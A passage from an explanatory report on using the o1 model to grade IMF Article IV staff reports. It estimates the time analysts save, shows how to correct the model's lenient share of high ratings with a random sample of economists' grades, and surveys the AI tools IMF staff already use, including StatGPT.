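The results also varied widely between the analysts. The analyst who knew the most about banking took 1.9 minutes per question without AI and 1.2 minutes with AI and follow-up, but agreement with the earlier team fell from 73 to 67 percent. For the analyst who knew the most about AI, agreement rose from 33 to 75 percent. With only three analysts, these differences could easily be luck, but IMF economists are experts in their subject, so the first analyst's results may better indicate how AI would affect their work.

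If the average times applied to the IMF's 40 yes/no questions, using AI with follow-up would save nearly two hours per report, or about 250 hours for the 133 reports from 2024. With the banking expert's times, it would save 28 minutes per report, or about 62 hours in all (both estimates are calculated here). Both may be too high for a full review, because an economist still has to read the report to rate it and can then answer many of the yes/no questions without searching.

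### Correcting the model's totals

The IMF may sometimes want to know only what share of all reports is good, without needing a reliable rating for each one. A model can help even if it is lenient, provided economists grade a random sample of the same reports. The sample shows how far the model's share is from theirs, and the IMF can subtract the difference:

corrected share = model's share in all reports − (model's share in the sample − economists' share in the sample)

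In 2024, o1 rated 68 percent of reports high. Suppose economists had graded only 40 of the reports, chosen at random, and had rated 21 of them high, while o1 rated 27 of the same 40 high. The difference is 6 out of 40, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting that from 68 percent would give a corrected share of 53 percent. The economists actually graded all 133 reports and rated 54 percent of them high.

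*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2026), by the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, argues that researchers who use a model's labels as measurements need a sample of human labels for comparison, because otherwise they can't assess or account for the model's errors.

The correction removes the leniency from the total, but o1 is not accurate enough for its ratings to add much information. The 40 economists' grades alone would estimate the share of good reports to within about 13 percentage points. Adding o1's ratings of all 133 reports would narrow this margin to about 12 points, or to 11 if the IMF gave o1's ratings the best possible weight (calculated here). A model that agreed more closely with the economists would narrow it much more.

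The sample also has to come from the same period as the reports. In 2022, o1's share of high ratings was 44 percentage points above the economists', compared with 14 points in 2024. Correcting o1's 2022 share by the 2024 gap would give 54 percent, but the economists rated only 24 percent high.

This would matter for Ganum and Atashbar's suggestion to extend the model's ratings back to 2008 or earlier, a period for which no economists' ratings exist. The IMF would first have to ask economists to grade some of those older reports. Even then, the correction would apply only to the totals and wouldn't identify which reports the model had rated too high.

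### AI tools that IMF staff already use

IMF staff already have several AI tools. According to the IMF's *FY2027-FY2029 Medium-Term Budget* (2026), these have moved from "targeted pilots to scaled deployment". The budget lists Microsoft Copilot, a Guidance Note Bot from the department that oversees surveillance policy, and in-house tools such as AIDA 1.5 and Talk2Manuals. Its summary of the tools doesn't mention grading staff reports.

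The IMF's *FY2026—Budget Outturn* (2026) reports that $3.0 million of the $130.3 million in capital spending for the year to April 2026 went to AI, and that use of AIDA and Copilot was expanding. The IMF concluded 133 Article IV consultations that year.

IMF researchers also use models to classify documents. Ganum and Atashbar cite a 2025 IMF working paper that sorted sentences from more than 75,000 central bank documents by topic, policy stance, sentiment and audience.

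Another IMF project restricts the model to a task where its errors do less harm. The IMF paper *StatGPT* (2026) reports that general chatbots often gave plausible but wrong figures when asked for official statistics. In the StatGPT system, the model instead writes a query to a statistical agency's database, which returns the published number. A review of staff reports can't fully copy this because no database holds the right rating, but the IMF could limit the model to finding and quoting relevant passages and leave the ratings to the economists.

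The budget also says that the IMF plans to adopt an "AI value calculator", but doesn't explain what the calculator will measure. To decide whether a model is worth using for these reviews, the IMF would need to time economists working with and without it, and include the time they spend correcting its answers.
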